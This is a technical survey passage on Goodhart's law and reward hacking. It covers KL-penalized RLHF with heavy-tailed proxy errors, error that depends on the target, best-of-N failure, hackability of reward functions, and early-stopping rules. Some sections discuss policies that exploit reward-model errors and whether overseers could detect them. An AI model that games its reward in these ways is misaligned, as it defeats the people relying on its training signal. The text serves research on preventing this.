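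*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that the optimal policy's gain in reward depends on the sum of the KL divergences in both directions, not just the one in the penalty. For this policy, ln(π/π0) equals U/β minus a constant. The average of ln(π/π0) under π minus its average under π0 is the sum of the two divergences, so the gain is exactly β times that sum. For replies A and B, the gain is 0.417 × (0.144 + 0.071), or the 0.09 points calculated above.

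### From distributions to language models

Theorem 1 concerns a distribution of rewards, but a language model controls only its next token, a word or piece of a word, at each step. Theorem 3 shows that a model can nevertheless produce the distribution that the proof requires. It makes the following assumptions:

- Each choice has a certain result. In a language model, the chosen token simply joins the end of the text.
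- Every text ends, either with an end marker or at a maximum length.
- The reward depends only on the finished text.

Under these assumptions, the construction for rewards also applies to texts. It multiplies the base probability of every text whose reward exceeds t by one factor and the probability of every other text by another. This does not change the relative probabilities of texts with the same reward, so the KL divergence from the base is the same for the distribution over texts as for the distribution over rewards.

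The new model then chooses each token with its probability, given the text so far, under the new distribution over texts. The product of these probabilities over a text is the probability the construction requires. The divergences at each step add up to the divergence for the whole text, so the average divergence per token is also below ε.

In the power-law example with a threshold of one million, the trained model is 10^13 times as likely as the base model to produce a text above the threshold. A beginning that leads to such a text with probability 10^(−18) under the base model, the same as the base model's overall chance, stays exactly as likely as before. A beginning with a probability of 10^(−10) becomes about 1,000 times as likely, and 99.9% of its continuations then end above the threshold. The trained model therefore writes almost exactly like the base model except in the rare cases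 where the text so far is much more likely than usual to lead to an extreme reward.

The first assumption excludes many agents. If an agent's reward is heavy-tailed because it occasionally wins a lottery, the agent can't choose actions that make it win more often, so the construction fails. An agent that exploits a bug can often repeat the exploit, so the result may still hold for it, but the proof doesn't cover that case.

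Corollary 1 combines the results. Suppose the target V is light-tailed under the base model, but errors make the proxy U heavy-tailed. Then there are policies whose divergence from the base model goes to zero and whose average proxy reward goes to infinity, while their average V approaches a value no higher than the base model's. If V is standard normal in the power-law example, at most 0.024 of the 15 extra points of proxy reward can come from V, and the rest must be error.

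The corollary does not require the target and error to be independent, because the average of a light-tailed target cannot move far from its base value when the KL divergence is small. Under strong selection by threshold, the average target also returned to its base value, but that result relied on the error being independent of the target and having a much heavier tail.

### When the target is heavy-tailed too

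The corollary doesn't cover heavy-tailed targets. A reader raised this case in the comments on *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a forum post that presents the same theorems. The post's author replied that a KL bound places essentially no limit on the mean of a heavy-tailed quantity, so anything could happen to the average target. The target could stay finite while the error went to infinity, or the reverse, or both could go to infinity. According to the post, the average target could even go to minus infinity.

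When target and error have the same power-law tail, the training objective is nearly the same whether a policy raises the target or only the error. Suppose the two are independent, each with the tail x^(−3). A proxy reward above a million is then due to a large target about half the time and to a large error the other half. If training raises the probability of all such texts equally, as in the proof of Theorem 1, the 15-point rise in proxy reward splits into about 7.5 points of target and 7.5 of error. A policy that raises the probability only of texts with large errors earns practically the same proxy reward with no gain in target, and diverges from the base model by a further 0.000007 nats. A policy that does the same for texts with large targets has practically the same reward and divergence, but gains 15 points of target.

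The reader expected both tails to be very heavy, and about equally heavy, and concluded that one could predict effectively nothing about real cases without assuming independence. The author expected the error to have the heavier tail, because Goodhart's law is common in practice and systems that exploit their reward often reach very high values. The author thought most things work only because people watch their metrics and correct them when they stop tracking what matters. The author acknowledged that errors might be smaller than the target if the reward model were as capable as the policy and constantly received new data.

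That seems a reasonable guess about where large errors come from, but it is not a theorem. Even if the error has the heavier tail, the result depends on what the outputs with extreme errors are like, which a KL bound does not determine.

### Light-tailed, independent error

Theorem 4 is the positive result. If the target and error are independent and light-tailed, the target has no upper limit, and the proxy has a continuous distribution, then the average target under the optimal policy goes to infinity as β goes to zero.

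The optimal policy multiplies the probability of each output by e^(U/β), and since U = V + X, this factor is e^(V/β)·e^(X/β). Because the target V and the error X are independent, their joint density is also a product, so the policy tilts the distribution of V by e^(V/β) and that of X by e^(X/β) separately. The target therefore has the same distribution as if the engineer had trained on V itself with the same β.

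As β falls, the tilt gives increasing weight to outputs with high targets. For any level v, it multiplies the probability of outputs with a target above v + 1, relative to those below v, by at least e^(1/β). However rare the higher outputs were at first, they make up almost all the probability as β approaches zero, so the average target grows without bound.

Kwa and colleagues presented the theorem at NeurIPS in December 2024, but the proof in their appendix is circular. It splits the outputs at the median proxy reward under the optimal policy and bounds the average target from below by an expression that includes half of that average. Its last line assumes that this half tends to infinity, which is what the proof is supposed to show. The formal statement also omits the independence assumption that the surrounding text requires. The factorization above repairs the proof but shows that the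 theorem needs a stronger condition than light tails.

That condition requires e^(U/β) to have a finite mean for every β above 0. Otherwise no optimal policy exists at small β, and the limit in the theorem is undefined. Tails thinner than every exponential satisfy this condition, but exponential tails don't. If the error is exponential with mean 1 and the target is standard normal, an optimal policy exists only for β above 1. The average target is 1/β, so it never reaches 1. At β = 1.01, the average target is 0.99, the average error is 101, and the policy is about 96 nats from the base model. Selection by a high threshold led to the same plateau at 1 for this pair of distributions.

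When the condition holds, the amount of error doesn't affect the target at a given β. For a normal target with standard deviation σV, the average target rises by σV²/β. But the error increases the divergence. If target and error are normal with equal variances, the average target rises about 71% as much for a given divergence as it would with a perfect proxy, the same ratio as for best-of-N.

The same factorization applies when the target has a maximum. If answers start out equally likely to be right (V = 1) or wrong (V = 0), the optimal policy is right 73% of the time at β = 1, 88% at β = 0.5 and 99.3% at β = 0.2. The engineer controls how strongly the target is tilted by choosing β, whereas under threshold selection the error's tail determined this in the limit.

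### Whether training would find the bad policies

Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that Theorems 1 and 3 show only that bad policies with a small divergence exist, not that training finds them. If β is fixed, they think it more likely that the divergence and the reward grow together, which might allow the target to rise as well.

This is easier to calculate when the error has a maximum, because an optimal policy then exists for every β. Suppose the target is standard normal and the error is independent of it, with a tail of x^(−3) cut off at one million. At β = 1, the average target rises by 1, just as it would without any error. But nearly every output has an error close to a million, and the KL divergence is about 54 nats instead of the 0.5 nats needed to raise the target alone. The gain in the target depends on the error and target being independent even among outputs that the base model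 would almost never produce.

A limit on the divergence makes things worse. Kwa and colleagues think the average target would probably stay near its base value in this case. They consider an AI that can adjust the quality of its answers, how often it exploits errors in the reward, and how severe each exploit is. Once exploits supply most of the reward, making them rarer loses a fraction of a very large reward, while lowering quality loses only a few points. So the AI reduces its divergence by lowering quality.

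The example above shows this for independent errors. With a KL limit of 1 nat, the best policy produces an error close to a million in about 2.6% of outputs, which raises the average proxy reward by about 25,000. To stay within the limit, β must be about 25,000, so the average target rises by only 0.00004. With a perfect proxy, it would rise by 1.41 under the same limit.

Their other case is an objective that applies a bounded function, such as a sigmoid, to the average reward and then subtracts the penalty. If the function cannot exceed 1 and U is heavy-tailed, some policies with a huge average reward and almost no divergence bring the objective arbitrarily close to 1. Any policy that brings it within 0.01 of 1 must have a penalty of at most 0.01. With β = 1 and a standard normal target, such a policy's average target is at most 0.14 above the base model's.

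In all of these cases, the optimizer has to reach the extreme outputs. Under the power law, the base model would produce a reward above a million once in 10^18 texts, which is far more than any training run generates. For a tail of e^(−√x), a 15-point rise using the same threshold also needs only about 0.015 nats of KL divergence, but the base model exceeds that threshold with probability about 10^(−434). An optimizer that learns from its own samples could more plausibly start with rewards above 100, which occur once in a million texts under the power law. Exploiting those for a 15-point rise takes about 1 nat, much more than the theorem's vanishing divergence but still far less than the 112.5 nats in the normal case.

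A commenter on *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* objected that people would notice a model learning such a policy. The model would probably have to produce some of the extreme outputs during training, and rewards large enough to change the policy despite their rarity would be trivial to catch as outliers. The commenter's one exception was a model that has come to pursue its reward signal, works out how the reward function behaves, and produces an extreme output without having tried it before.

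The author accepted the criticism and changed the post to say that such policies could be difficult, rather than impossible, to detect from their actions. Someone who reads 1,000 outputs of the policy with the threshold of one million has about a 1% chance of seeing an extreme one. But the training log would show a reward of over a million among rewards that average 1.5. The author was still concerned about future training methods that optimize better and whose inner workings people can't inspect, for example an agent that learns from situations it only simulates internally.

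The objection is strong for current training, provided someone looks at the rewards. It is weaker where very large rewards can be legitimate, because an outlier may be a success. The post gives the example of an agent trained to maximize its expected wealth. Its optimal policy might include a tiny chance of hacking its bank account or causing hyperinflation, so that its balance exceeds 10^100 dollars. That balance would not benefit its owners proportionately.

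### Bounded reward and its cost

The simplest remedy is to bound the reward itself, for example between −1 and 1. This limits how much any single output can contribute to the average, which applying a bounded function to the average does not. With rewards in this range, a KL divergence of D nats can raise the average by at most √(2D), so 0.0003 nats can raise it by at most 0.024 points instead of 15. Other remedies change the penalty. For example, Zhang and colleagues replace KL with a Rényi divergence, which weighs large probability ratios more heavily.

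Clipping the reward discards important information if the target itself is heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent whose true reward is profit. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, and with clipped rewards, the size of a gain or loss beyond the clipping limits would not affect the agent's reward. Suppose a strategy earns 1 on 99 days out of 100 and loses 1,000 on the other day. Its average profit is −9.01 per day, but if rewards are clipped to between −1 and 1, its average reward is 0.98, close to the maximum, because the loss of 1,000 counts as a loss of only 1.

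Clipping a reward can be harmless when the reward is already only a rough proxy. Researchers who train agents on Atari games, for example, routinely clip each change in the score to between −1 and 1. RLHF rewards are also proxies, but Kwa and colleagues caution that clipping them could introduce a new misspecification.

A bound also limits only the size of an error, not where it occurs. In the earlier example, the AI overrates one plan in a million by 100 points. Clipping its ratings at 10, the most any plan is worth, would reduce this error to 10 points. But in a search of ten million plans, about ten worthless ones would still tie for first place with any plan really worth 10 points.

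## Counterexamples and theorems when the error depends on the target

The theorems on threshold selection and the positive theorem on KL-penalized training all assume that the error is independent of the target. The reviewer of *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* who objected to this assumption with the example of smiling figures also gave an example of people rating alignment proposals. A capable judge usually assesses a proposal well, but that assessment fails completely if the proposal contains superhumanly clever manipulation.

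Thomas and Kwa had already conceded much of the objection in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, where they call independence a "really strong" assumption and acknowledge that real cases violate it. Complicated or heavily optimized plans probably have larger effects, for better or worse, and are harder to evaluate, so both target and error vary more among them. Sometimes the dependence helps, since a very good plan may be easier to evaluate if it comes with a formal proof that anyone can check.

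They advised anyone who relies on a flawed evaluator to have one of three things: a reason to believe its errors are light-tailed, a reason why training differs from selecting on high ratings, or an explanation of why the dependence between error and target works in their favour. A commenter replied that independence is such a bad assumption that this leaves little more than the third option, which is almost no advice. Thomas agreed that the assumption is strong but expected similar results to hold under much weaker ones. He suggested that it might be enough for the error to be light-tailed at every value of the target, provided the target is reasonably well behaved, but this is false even when all the errors are normal.

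### Normal errors on only some outcomes

Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in a footnote. The target V is standard normal. The error is normal with mean zero and variance 4 when V lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. This error is light-tailed, and the proxy is unbiased at every value of the target. They state that the average V among outcomes whose proxy value reaches a threshold t goes to 0 as t grows, but the correct limit is 1.

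An outcome can reach the threshold t either because V is at least t and there is no error, or because V lies between −1 and 1 and the error makes up the difference. At t = 10, the second case is more than 10^16 times as likely as the first, so practically all survivors have V between −1 and 1. The error has the same variance throughout that range, but an outcome with V = 1 needs an error of only 9, while one with V = −1 needs 11. The outcome with V = 1 is therefore about 179 times as likely to survive. This factor grows without limit as t rises, so the survivors concentrate increasingly near V = 1.

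The footnote's main point still holds, because the average target stops growing even though the error is light-tailed and unbiased. But its limit of 1 is better than the average of 0 from a random pick, so this example is not catastrophic by Kwa and colleagues' definition. It becomes catastrophic if the same normal error occurs only where V lies between −2 and −1, because the survivors then concentrate at V = −1, which is worse than a random pick.

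| Where the error occurs | Correlation of proxy and target | Average target at threshold 10 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everywhere (independent) | 0.45 | 2.1 | Infinite |
| Only where V is between −1 and 1 | 0.52 | 0.57 | 1 |
| Only where V is between −2 and −1 | 0.80 | −1.2 | −1 |

The proxy with the highest correlation gives the worst result. Each change to the independent case only removed errors, yet strong selection went from unlimited success to harm. With independent errors, the average target at a threshold of 100 is about 20, and the other 80 points come from error. Once the proxy rates excellent outcomes correctly, an outcome worth 20 scores only 20, well below mediocre outcomes that the proxy overrates by 99. When Kwa first posted the counterexample, he remarked that success under light-tailed independent error can come "for the wrong reason", because the proxy has to overestimate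 excellent outcomes as much as poor ones.

### When the widest errors fall on bad outcomes

Gui and colleagues prove a result about normal errors whose standard deviation depends on the target. Suppose the target is bounded, the error at target value v is normal with mean zero and standard deviation σ(v), and σ is continuous with a single maximum. As the score goes to infinity, the average target at that score approaches the value of v where σ is largest. The average target under best-of-N approaches the same value as N grows, even if that value is below the average of the base distribution.

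The reason is visible in the logarithm of the probability density of a score s at target v, which is, up to a constant,

−(s − v)²/(2σ(v)²) − ln σ(v).

Expanding the square gives a term −s²/(2σ(v)²), which depends on the target v only through the width of the error, σ(v), and a term sv/σ(v)², which also contains v directly. The first term grows with s² and the second only with s, so at a high enough score s, any difference in width outweighs any difference in the target's value.

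The concession about plans with large effects fits this result. Suppose half of all plans are worth 1 and half are worth −2, and a judge scores them with unbiased, normally distributed error. The error's standard deviation equals the size of the plan's effect, so it is 1 for good plans and 2 for bad ones. A score of 2 is 9 times as likely to come from a good plan as from a bad one, and a score of 4 is still twice as likely. But a score of 5 is about 3 times as likely to come from a bad plan, and a score of 10 about 3 billion times as likely. A random plan is worth −0.5 on average, but an unlimited search for the plan this judge rates highest ends with one worth −2.

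If the best possible plan were worth 3 instead of 1, with errors still proportional to the size of the effect, the good plans would have the widest errors and the same search would find them. The outcome of a strong search here depends on which plans are hardest to judge, so the result doesn't show that dependence is harmful in itself.

In simulations with a target spread evenly between −√3 and √3, Gui and colleagues found that the harm can appear in searches of moderate size. When errors were wider for low targets, the target value of the best-of-N pick clearly rose and then fell within 512 samples in four of six settings. The largest fall was 1.94, which left the pick worse than a random one. In one of these four settings, the proxy still had a rank accuracy of 0.828. When errors were wider for high targets, best-of-N did best at 512 samples in all six settings.

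### How many samples the failure takes

The limit says nothing about when wide errors start to dominate. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, estimate this for questions with right and wrong answers. Best-of-N succeeds only if the highest score among the right answers beats the highest score among the wrong ones. If both kinds of score are normal, the highest of n draws is roughly μ + σ√(2 ln n), with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Right answers may start with a higher mean, but if wrong answers have a larger standard deviation, their maximum grows faster and eventually overtakes. Setting the two maxima equal and solving for n gives

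n* = exp(lead²/(2·gap²)),

where the lead is the difference between the means and the gap is the difference between the standard deviations. With a lead of 1 and a gap of 0.25, n* is e^8, or about 3,000. Halving the gap to 0.125 raises it to e^32, or about 80 trillion, while doubling it to 0.5 lowers it to about 7. A slight difference in width is therefore harmless in any practical search, and a moderate one can matter almost at once.

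Yano and colleagues present the formula as a first approximation, and it is quite rough. In the example, the two maxima are equal when each is four standard deviations above its mean. The expression √(2 ln n) reaches 4 at n = 3,000, but the median maximum of n normal draws doesn't reach 4 until n is about 22,000. The table shows how often best-of-N returns a right answer if half of all answers are right, with standard deviations of 1 for right answers and 1.25 for wrong ones.

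| Samples N | Chance of a right answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 62% |
| 30 | 74% |
| 1,000 | 67% |
| 3,000 | 63% |
| 44,000 | 50% |
| One million | 32% |

The best N is about 30, a hundredth of n*, and selection doesn't lose all its benefit until N reaches about 44,000. After that the chance keeps falling toward zero, whereas under independent heavy-tailed error it would have stopped falling at 50%.

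Yano and colleagues also propose a rule for stopping early when nobody knows which answers are right. The rule fits two normal distributions to the reward model's scores, treats the one with the higher mean as the right answers, and calculates n*. The search stops early if n* is smaller than the planned number of samples and the presumed wrong answers have the wider distribution. In the example, stopping at 3,000 samples would avoid the worst of the decline but still return a right answer 11 percentage points less often than stopping at 30. The rule also fails if the wrong answers have the higher mean score, a case in which a warning would be especially useful.

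Whether best-of-N raises accuracy at small N doesn't determine whether it does so in the limit. Best-of-2 beats a single sample if a right answer outscores a wrong one more than half the time, whereas the limit depends on the tails of the score distributions. Accuracy can rise or fall at first, and in either case it can end up higher or lower in the limit. For instance, if right answers have a lower mean score but a wider distribution, accuracy falls at first and then rises toward 100%, so someone who tested only a few samples would wrongly reject the proxy.

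### Strong, weak and benign cases

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, set out to drop the independence assumption altogether. El-Mhamdi and Hoang had classified outcomes by the correlation between proxy and target among the selected outcomes. The newer scheme puts more emphasis on the average target as the threshold rises:

- In the benign case, the correlation goes to zero, but the average target still goes to its maximum.
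- In the weak case, the average target stays below some level short of its maximum.
- In the strong case, the average target goes to its minimum.

There is also a case with no Goodhart effect, in which the correlation stays positive and the target goes to its maximum. The judge who rates plans worth 1 and −2 is an example of the strong case. The weak case is very broad. It includes a target that levels off at 1, one that returns to its base mean, and one that falls to −1 when its minimum is lower. For someone deciding whether to run a search, the difference between levelling off at 1 and falling to −1 matters more than the fact that both count as weak.

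Their first theorem concerns a target and an error that are jointly normal, with variances σV² and σX² and covariance c. The average target at a high threshold t is then approximately

t·(σV² + c)/(σV² + σX² + 2c).

Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that the target has the larger variance. The fraction is then positive, so the average target grows without limit. This is the benign case because the target keeps growing while the correlation among the selected outcomes shrinks in proportion to 1/t. A negative covariance can even help. With σV² = 4, σX² = 1 and c = −1.5, the target rises by 1.25 for each point of proxy score, because the proxy underrates good outcomes.

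Without the assumption about the variances, the fraction can be negative. With σV² = 1, σX² = 4 and c = −1.5, the average target falls by 0.25 for each point of score. But σV² + c is also the covariance between proxy and target, so this happens only if the two are negatively correlated from the start. Here the correlation is −0.35, which anyone with ordinary data would notice. The theorem needs a positive correlation between proxy and target, and a larger variance of the target is one way to ensure it.

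Majka and El-Mhamdi conclude that dependence doesn't change the nature of the effect when both tails are light. Their proof supports this only for jointly normal variables, and the counterexample with normal errors confined to some outcomes shows that it is false in general. Joint normality is a much stronger condition than light tails, because it makes the average target a linear function of the score and gives the error the same spread at every value of the target. This excludes the kind of dependence that caused the failures above.

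Their second result is an example with a heavy-tailed error. The target V is exponential with mean 1. The error is X = √(1 + E), where E, given V, is exponential with mean 1/V, so outcomes with a low target tend to have large errors. Over all outcomes, the error exceeds x with probability 1/x² for x above 1. At a threshold of 100, the average target is about 0.0001, and it goes to zero as the threshold rises. An independent error with the same tail would leave the average near 1.

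They add that the target falls faster if the error's tail is lighter. Replacing the square root with a fourth root gives a tail of 1/x⁴, which lowers the average target at a threshold of 100 to about 10^(−8). This is true at a fixed threshold, but fewer outcomes reach that threshold when the tail is lighter. One in 10,000 reaches it with the square root, compared with one in 100 million with the fourth root. In both versions the average target approaches the fraction of outcomes that reach the threshold, so at 20 bits of selection it is about one in a million with either root. This is because changing the root changes the sizes of the errors but not their order. The harm comes from the link between low targets and large errors, and has almost nothing to do with the weight of the tail.

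### The expected target at an extreme score

Gui and colleagues prove an identity for best-of-N that needs neither independence nor any assumption about tails. Let g(u) be the expected target of an outcome whose proxy score lies at quantile u of the base distribution, so that g(0.99) describes outcomes that outscore 99% of the others. A sample at quantile u wins if the other N − 1 samples all score lower, which has probability u^(N−1). Adding up over the N samples and over all quantiles gives the expected target of the winner:

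∫ g(u)·N·u^(N−1) du, with u running from 0 to 1.

If g never falls as the score rises, drawing more samples never hurts. If g rises and then falls, the best-of-N curve has at most one peak, so once an additional sample stops helping, no later one will help. In general, the curve cannot have more turning points than g. The (N + 1)th sample matters only if it beats the best of the first N, so what it adds depends mainly on how g behaves near the top 1/N of scores.

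The identity depends only on how the scores rank the answers, so the tail of the error alone does not determine whether best-of-N succeeds. With right and wrong answers and an independent Student t error, best-of-N eventually does no better than a random pick. Replacing every score U by its arctangent, which lies between −1.6 and 1.6, gives a new proxy with bounded error. This proxy ranks all answers exactly as before, so best-of-N fails in exactly the same way. Conversely, replacing each score U of a proxy with normal error by e^U makes the error heavy-tailed, but best-of-N still approaches picking a right answer every time.

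So a light tail is not enough to prevent failure, and a heavy tail is not enough to cause it, unless the error is independent of the target. Independence fixes the scale on which the tail has a meaning: after either transformation, the error depends on the target and the theorems no longer apply. (Training with a KL penalty does respond to such a change of scale, because it weights each output by e^(U/β). Bounding the reward can therefore limit what training does even though it leaves best-of-N unchanged.)

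Dependence between the error and the target may also explain an apparent conflict between theory and experiment. Kwa and colleagues found that the open reward models they examined looked light-tailed, yet the true reward eventually fell in the experiments of Gao and colleagues. Light-tailed independent errors would not produce such a fall. Kwa and colleagues suspect that outputs chosen for high error also have features that are bad by the true standard. They add that the reward models in those experiments may have had heavy-tailed errors, or that better search methods might find heavy tails in the open models too. They suggest trying to build reward models whose errors are unrelated to what people care about. The calculations above make this a sensible aim, though the errors would have to be unrelated among the highest-scoring outputs, not just on average.

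The line between regressional and extremal Goodhart also becomes less sharp. Thomas and Kwa assumed independence because they wanted to study the regressional kind, and in the discussion of *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* they call extremal Goodhart "overall more important". The judge whose errors are proportional to a plan's effect has features of both. The errors are ordinary unbiased noise, as in the regressional kind, and neither the judge nor the plans change at any boundary. Yet the average value of a plan rises with its score only up to a score of 2 and then falls, as in the extremal kind. The reviewer's unfamiliar domains can have the same effect. If the proxy makes small errors in ordinary worlds and much wider ones in worlds full of smiling figures, strong selection mostly yields worlds full of smiling figures, and the result is only as good as those worlds are on average.

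To predict the result of a search, we therefore have to know g near the top. Ordinary data contain little information about g there, because only about one in 1,000 random outcomes lies in the top thousandth. If we can generate many outcomes but check only a few, it is better to check those with the highest scores. For a search of 1,000 samples, this means running the search repeatedly and judging only the winner of each run. This doesn't help if the search is too large to run even once, or if the outcomes are dangerous to try or people can't judge them correctly.

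## Results for reinforcement learning with a misspecified reward

The theorems on selection treat each outcome as a single draw, but an agent that acts over time affects which situations it meets later. Researchers usually model such an agent with a Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in some state, takes an action and receives a reward, and the next state depends only on the current state and the action. The agent's policy gives the probability of each action in each state. A discount factor γ below 1 gives a reward t steps ahead γ^t times the weight of an immediate one.

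The target is now the average true reward, and the proxy is the average of the reward the agent trains on. The main results assume finitely many states and actions, so every reward has a maximum and no error can be heavy-tailed, but training on the wrong reward can still do serious harm.

### Policies as points in a polytope

A policy's occupancy measure gives how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted. Scaled to sum to 1, it is a probability distribution over state-action pairs. The policy's average reward is the sum of each pair's probability times its reward, so it is linear in the occupancy measure.

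*The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the set of possible occupancy measures as a convex polytope, a solid with flat sides. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains that its corners correspond to policies that always take the same action in a given state. A reward function is a direction in this space, and training moves the policy as far as possible in that direction.

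Suppose an AI assistant in a shop handles one request a day, which is equally likely to be a question or a complaint. It answers a question thoroughly with probability p and briefly otherwise, and it grants a refund after a complaint with probability q and refuses otherwise, so its policy is a point (p, q) in a square. The proxy is the customer's rating, which is 4 points higher after a thorough answer and 2 points higher after a refund. Since each kind of request arrives half the time, the average rating is 2p + q plus a constant. If the shop gains 6 from a thorough answer and loses 2 from a refund, the true reward is 3p − q. The proxy points in the direction (2, 1) and the true reward in the direction (3, −1), at an angle of 45°.

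### Why almost every proxy is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two reward functions hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. If no such pair exists, the rewards are unhackable. An unhackable proxy would be safe to optimize even if it differed from the true reward, because raising the average proxy reward could never lower the average true reward.

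One example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot either always cleans a given room or never does, but it becomes hackable if the robot can act at random. Cleaning only the attic, half of the time, is worth 0.5 by both measures. The proxy ranks this above always cleaning the kitchen and cleaning the attic 40% of the time, which is worth 0.4 by the proxy but 1.4 in truth.

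Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in every environment. Over all policies, including random ones, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or if one of them gives every policy the same value. This is because a policy that takes every action with positive probability lies inside the polytope, so a small change can move it in any direction. Unless the two rewards point the same way, some direction raises one and lowers the other. In the shop, granting more refunds does this, and such a direction would exist even if the angle between the rewards were 1° instead of 45°.

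Considering only policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy, or only those that are nearly deterministic, doesn't help, because both sets still contain small regions where policies can be varied in every direction. But if the set of policies is finite and they don't all have the same occupancy measure, there is always a non-trivial unhackable proxy that ranks them differently from the true reward.

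The definition is very strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. It treats a policy with a low proxy reward and a high true reward as a problem, although an optimizer would probably never find one. As an example, they note that an agent is very unlikely to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes. Hackability also does not indicate how large the loss is, and *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that it does not even show whether the trained policy does good or harm.

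*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applies the definition of unhackability to just two policies, a reference policy and the optimal policy for a repaired proxy. It requires only that the new policy not score higher than the reference on the proxy while scoring lower on the true reward. This is a much weaker guarantee, but it is close to what an engineer wants to know before replacing one policy with another.

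### Why the true reward rises and then falls

Karwowski and colleagues explain when a difference in direction becomes harmful. They assume that training roughly follows steepest ascent, which always moves the occupancy measure in the direction that raises the proxy fastest.

The shop's assistant might start by choosing at random, with p = q = 0.5 and a true reward of 1. Steepest ascent on the proxy moves it in the direction (2, 1) until p reaches 1, where q is 0.75 and the true reward is 2.25. Since p cannot rise further, the assistant then follows the edge of the square, granting refunds more often. This raises the proxy from 2.75 to 3 but lowers the true reward from 2.25 to 2. The best policy, which always answers thoroughly and never grants a refund, has a true reward of 3.

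The same thing can happen in larger polytopes. While the path runs through the interior, the true reward rises if its angle to the proxy is below 90°. Each time the path hits a wall it has to turn, and the true reward may then fall. The angle between the path and the proxy never shrinks, so later segments are riskier. A small angle between the two rewards makes a fall less likely. In the shop, any true reward within 26° of the proxy would rise all the way to the corner.

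This failure comes from a common outcome, whereas failures under heavy-tailed errors come from outcomes too rare to appear in ordinary data. The random policy grants a refund after half of all complaints, so anyone who compared the ratings of refunds with their cost would notice the error before training began.

Karwowski and colleagues tested how common the pattern is by training policies in four kinds of small environment: grids, grids with a cliff the agent can slip off, randomly generated decision processes, and trees. They paired each true reward with ten proxies, spaced evenly between it and an unrelated random reward. They controlled the optimization pressure with a parameter α, using two methods. The first adds α times the entropy (randomness) of the policy's choices to the reward. The second chooses each action with a probability proportional to e^(Q/α), where Q is the value of taking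 that action and acting optimally afterwards. They define the pressure as e^(−α), which is near 0 for an almost random policy and 1 for a policy that is optimal for the proxy.

In 19.3% of the experiments, which produced 30,400 data points, the true reward was lower at full pressure than at some weaker pressure. This percentage depends on how the rewards were sampled, so it isn't an estimate for real systems. The falls were also mostly small. In follow-up experiments that varied one parameter at a time, the average fall, including runs with no fall, was mostly below 3% of the difference between the best and worst policies. It grew with the angle between the true and proxy rewards but hardly depended on the number of states.

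### Stopping before the fall

If one knows that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ, one can stop training before the true reward could start to fall. Suppose the training path makes an angle φ with the proxy. The angle between the path and the true reward could then be as large as φ + θ, and the true reward falls if that angle exceeds 90°. Karwowski and colleagues therefore stop as soon as φ exceeds 90° − θ. In practice, they measure how much proxy reward the policy gains per unit of distance in occupancy space, and stop when this rate drops below sin θ times the length of the proxy's direction vector. They prove that this stopping point has the highest worst-case true reward of any point on the path, where the worst case is over all true rewards of a given size within θ of the proxy.

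In the shop, the edge of the square is at 63° to the proxy, so with θ = 45°, training stops at the edge and keeps the true reward of 2.25. If the shop actually gained 2 from a thorough answer and 6 from a refund, the true reward would be p + 3q. This is also at 45° to the proxy, but stopping at the edge would give 3.25 instead of 4. The rule cannot distinguish between the two cases, so it always stops at the edge in case further training would lower the true reward.

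In the experiments, the rule prevented every fall but lost an average of between 10% and 44% of the true reward, depending on the environment. Losses varied widely around these averages. In the randomly generated decision processes, at least half of the runs lost almost none of the true reward, while the worst lost nearly all of it.

The rule also needs a correct value of θ, and ordinary data may not provide one. In the earlier example, an AI gives one worthless plan in a million a rating of 100. If it chooses among exactly a million plans, with true values spread evenly between 0 and 10, and starts by choosing at random, the angle between its ratings and the true values is only 2°, yet full optimization ends with the worthless plan. With θ = 2°, steepest ascent stops at a policy that picks the worthless plan about 0.5% of the time and obtains an average value of about 9.75. With θ = 1°,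 the rule never stops the search, and the AI picks the worthless plan every time. A single plan accounts for the whole angle, so a random sample that missed it would give an estimate of zero.

### When a small average error is enough

A reward model typically comes with evidence that its average error on the training distribution is small. Whether this limits the loss after full optimization depends on which is fixed first, the distribution or the error.

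Suppose the training distribution gives every state-action pair a probability of at least m, and the reward model's average absolute error is ε. The error on any single pair is then at most ε/m, since a larger one would push the average above ε. The model's estimate of any policy's average reward is therefore also off by at most ε/m, and the policy with the highest estimate is at most 2ε/m worse than the truly best one. So for any training distribution that covers all pairs and any acceptable loss L > 0, an average error of at most Lm/2 guarantees a loss of at most L for every reward model, even when the policy fully optimizes the estimated reward.

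The guarantee fails if the error bound is fixed before the training distribution. For every ε above 0, there is a training distribution that covers all pairs, and a reward model with an average error below ε, such that full optimization leads to the worst possible policy. This happens when the worst policy's actions are extremely rare in the training data and the reward model overrates them enough to make that policy optimal under the model.

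The guarantee is useful in a small grid, where m might be one in a thousand, but worthless for a language model. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows more than 10^469 texts of 100 tokens, so some of them must have a probability below 10^(−469) under any training distribution, and ε would have to be correspondingly small.

A useful guarantee for a large system therefore needs a limit on how far the policy moves from the training distribution. Demski and Garrabrant's bound for random picks from the top fraction f of outcomes also applies to any policy that, in every state, takes each action at most 1/f times as often as it occurs there in the training data. This limit on the largest ratio is quite strict, and one can replace it with a limit on a kind of average.

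### Penalizing actions or occupancy

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) starts from a base policy and requires only that the proxy and the true reward have a positive correlation r over the states and actions that this policy visits. It defines reward hacking as optimizing the proxy and getting a lower true reward than the base policy achieves. By this definition, the shop's assistant does not hack its reward, because its true reward rises from 1 to 2.

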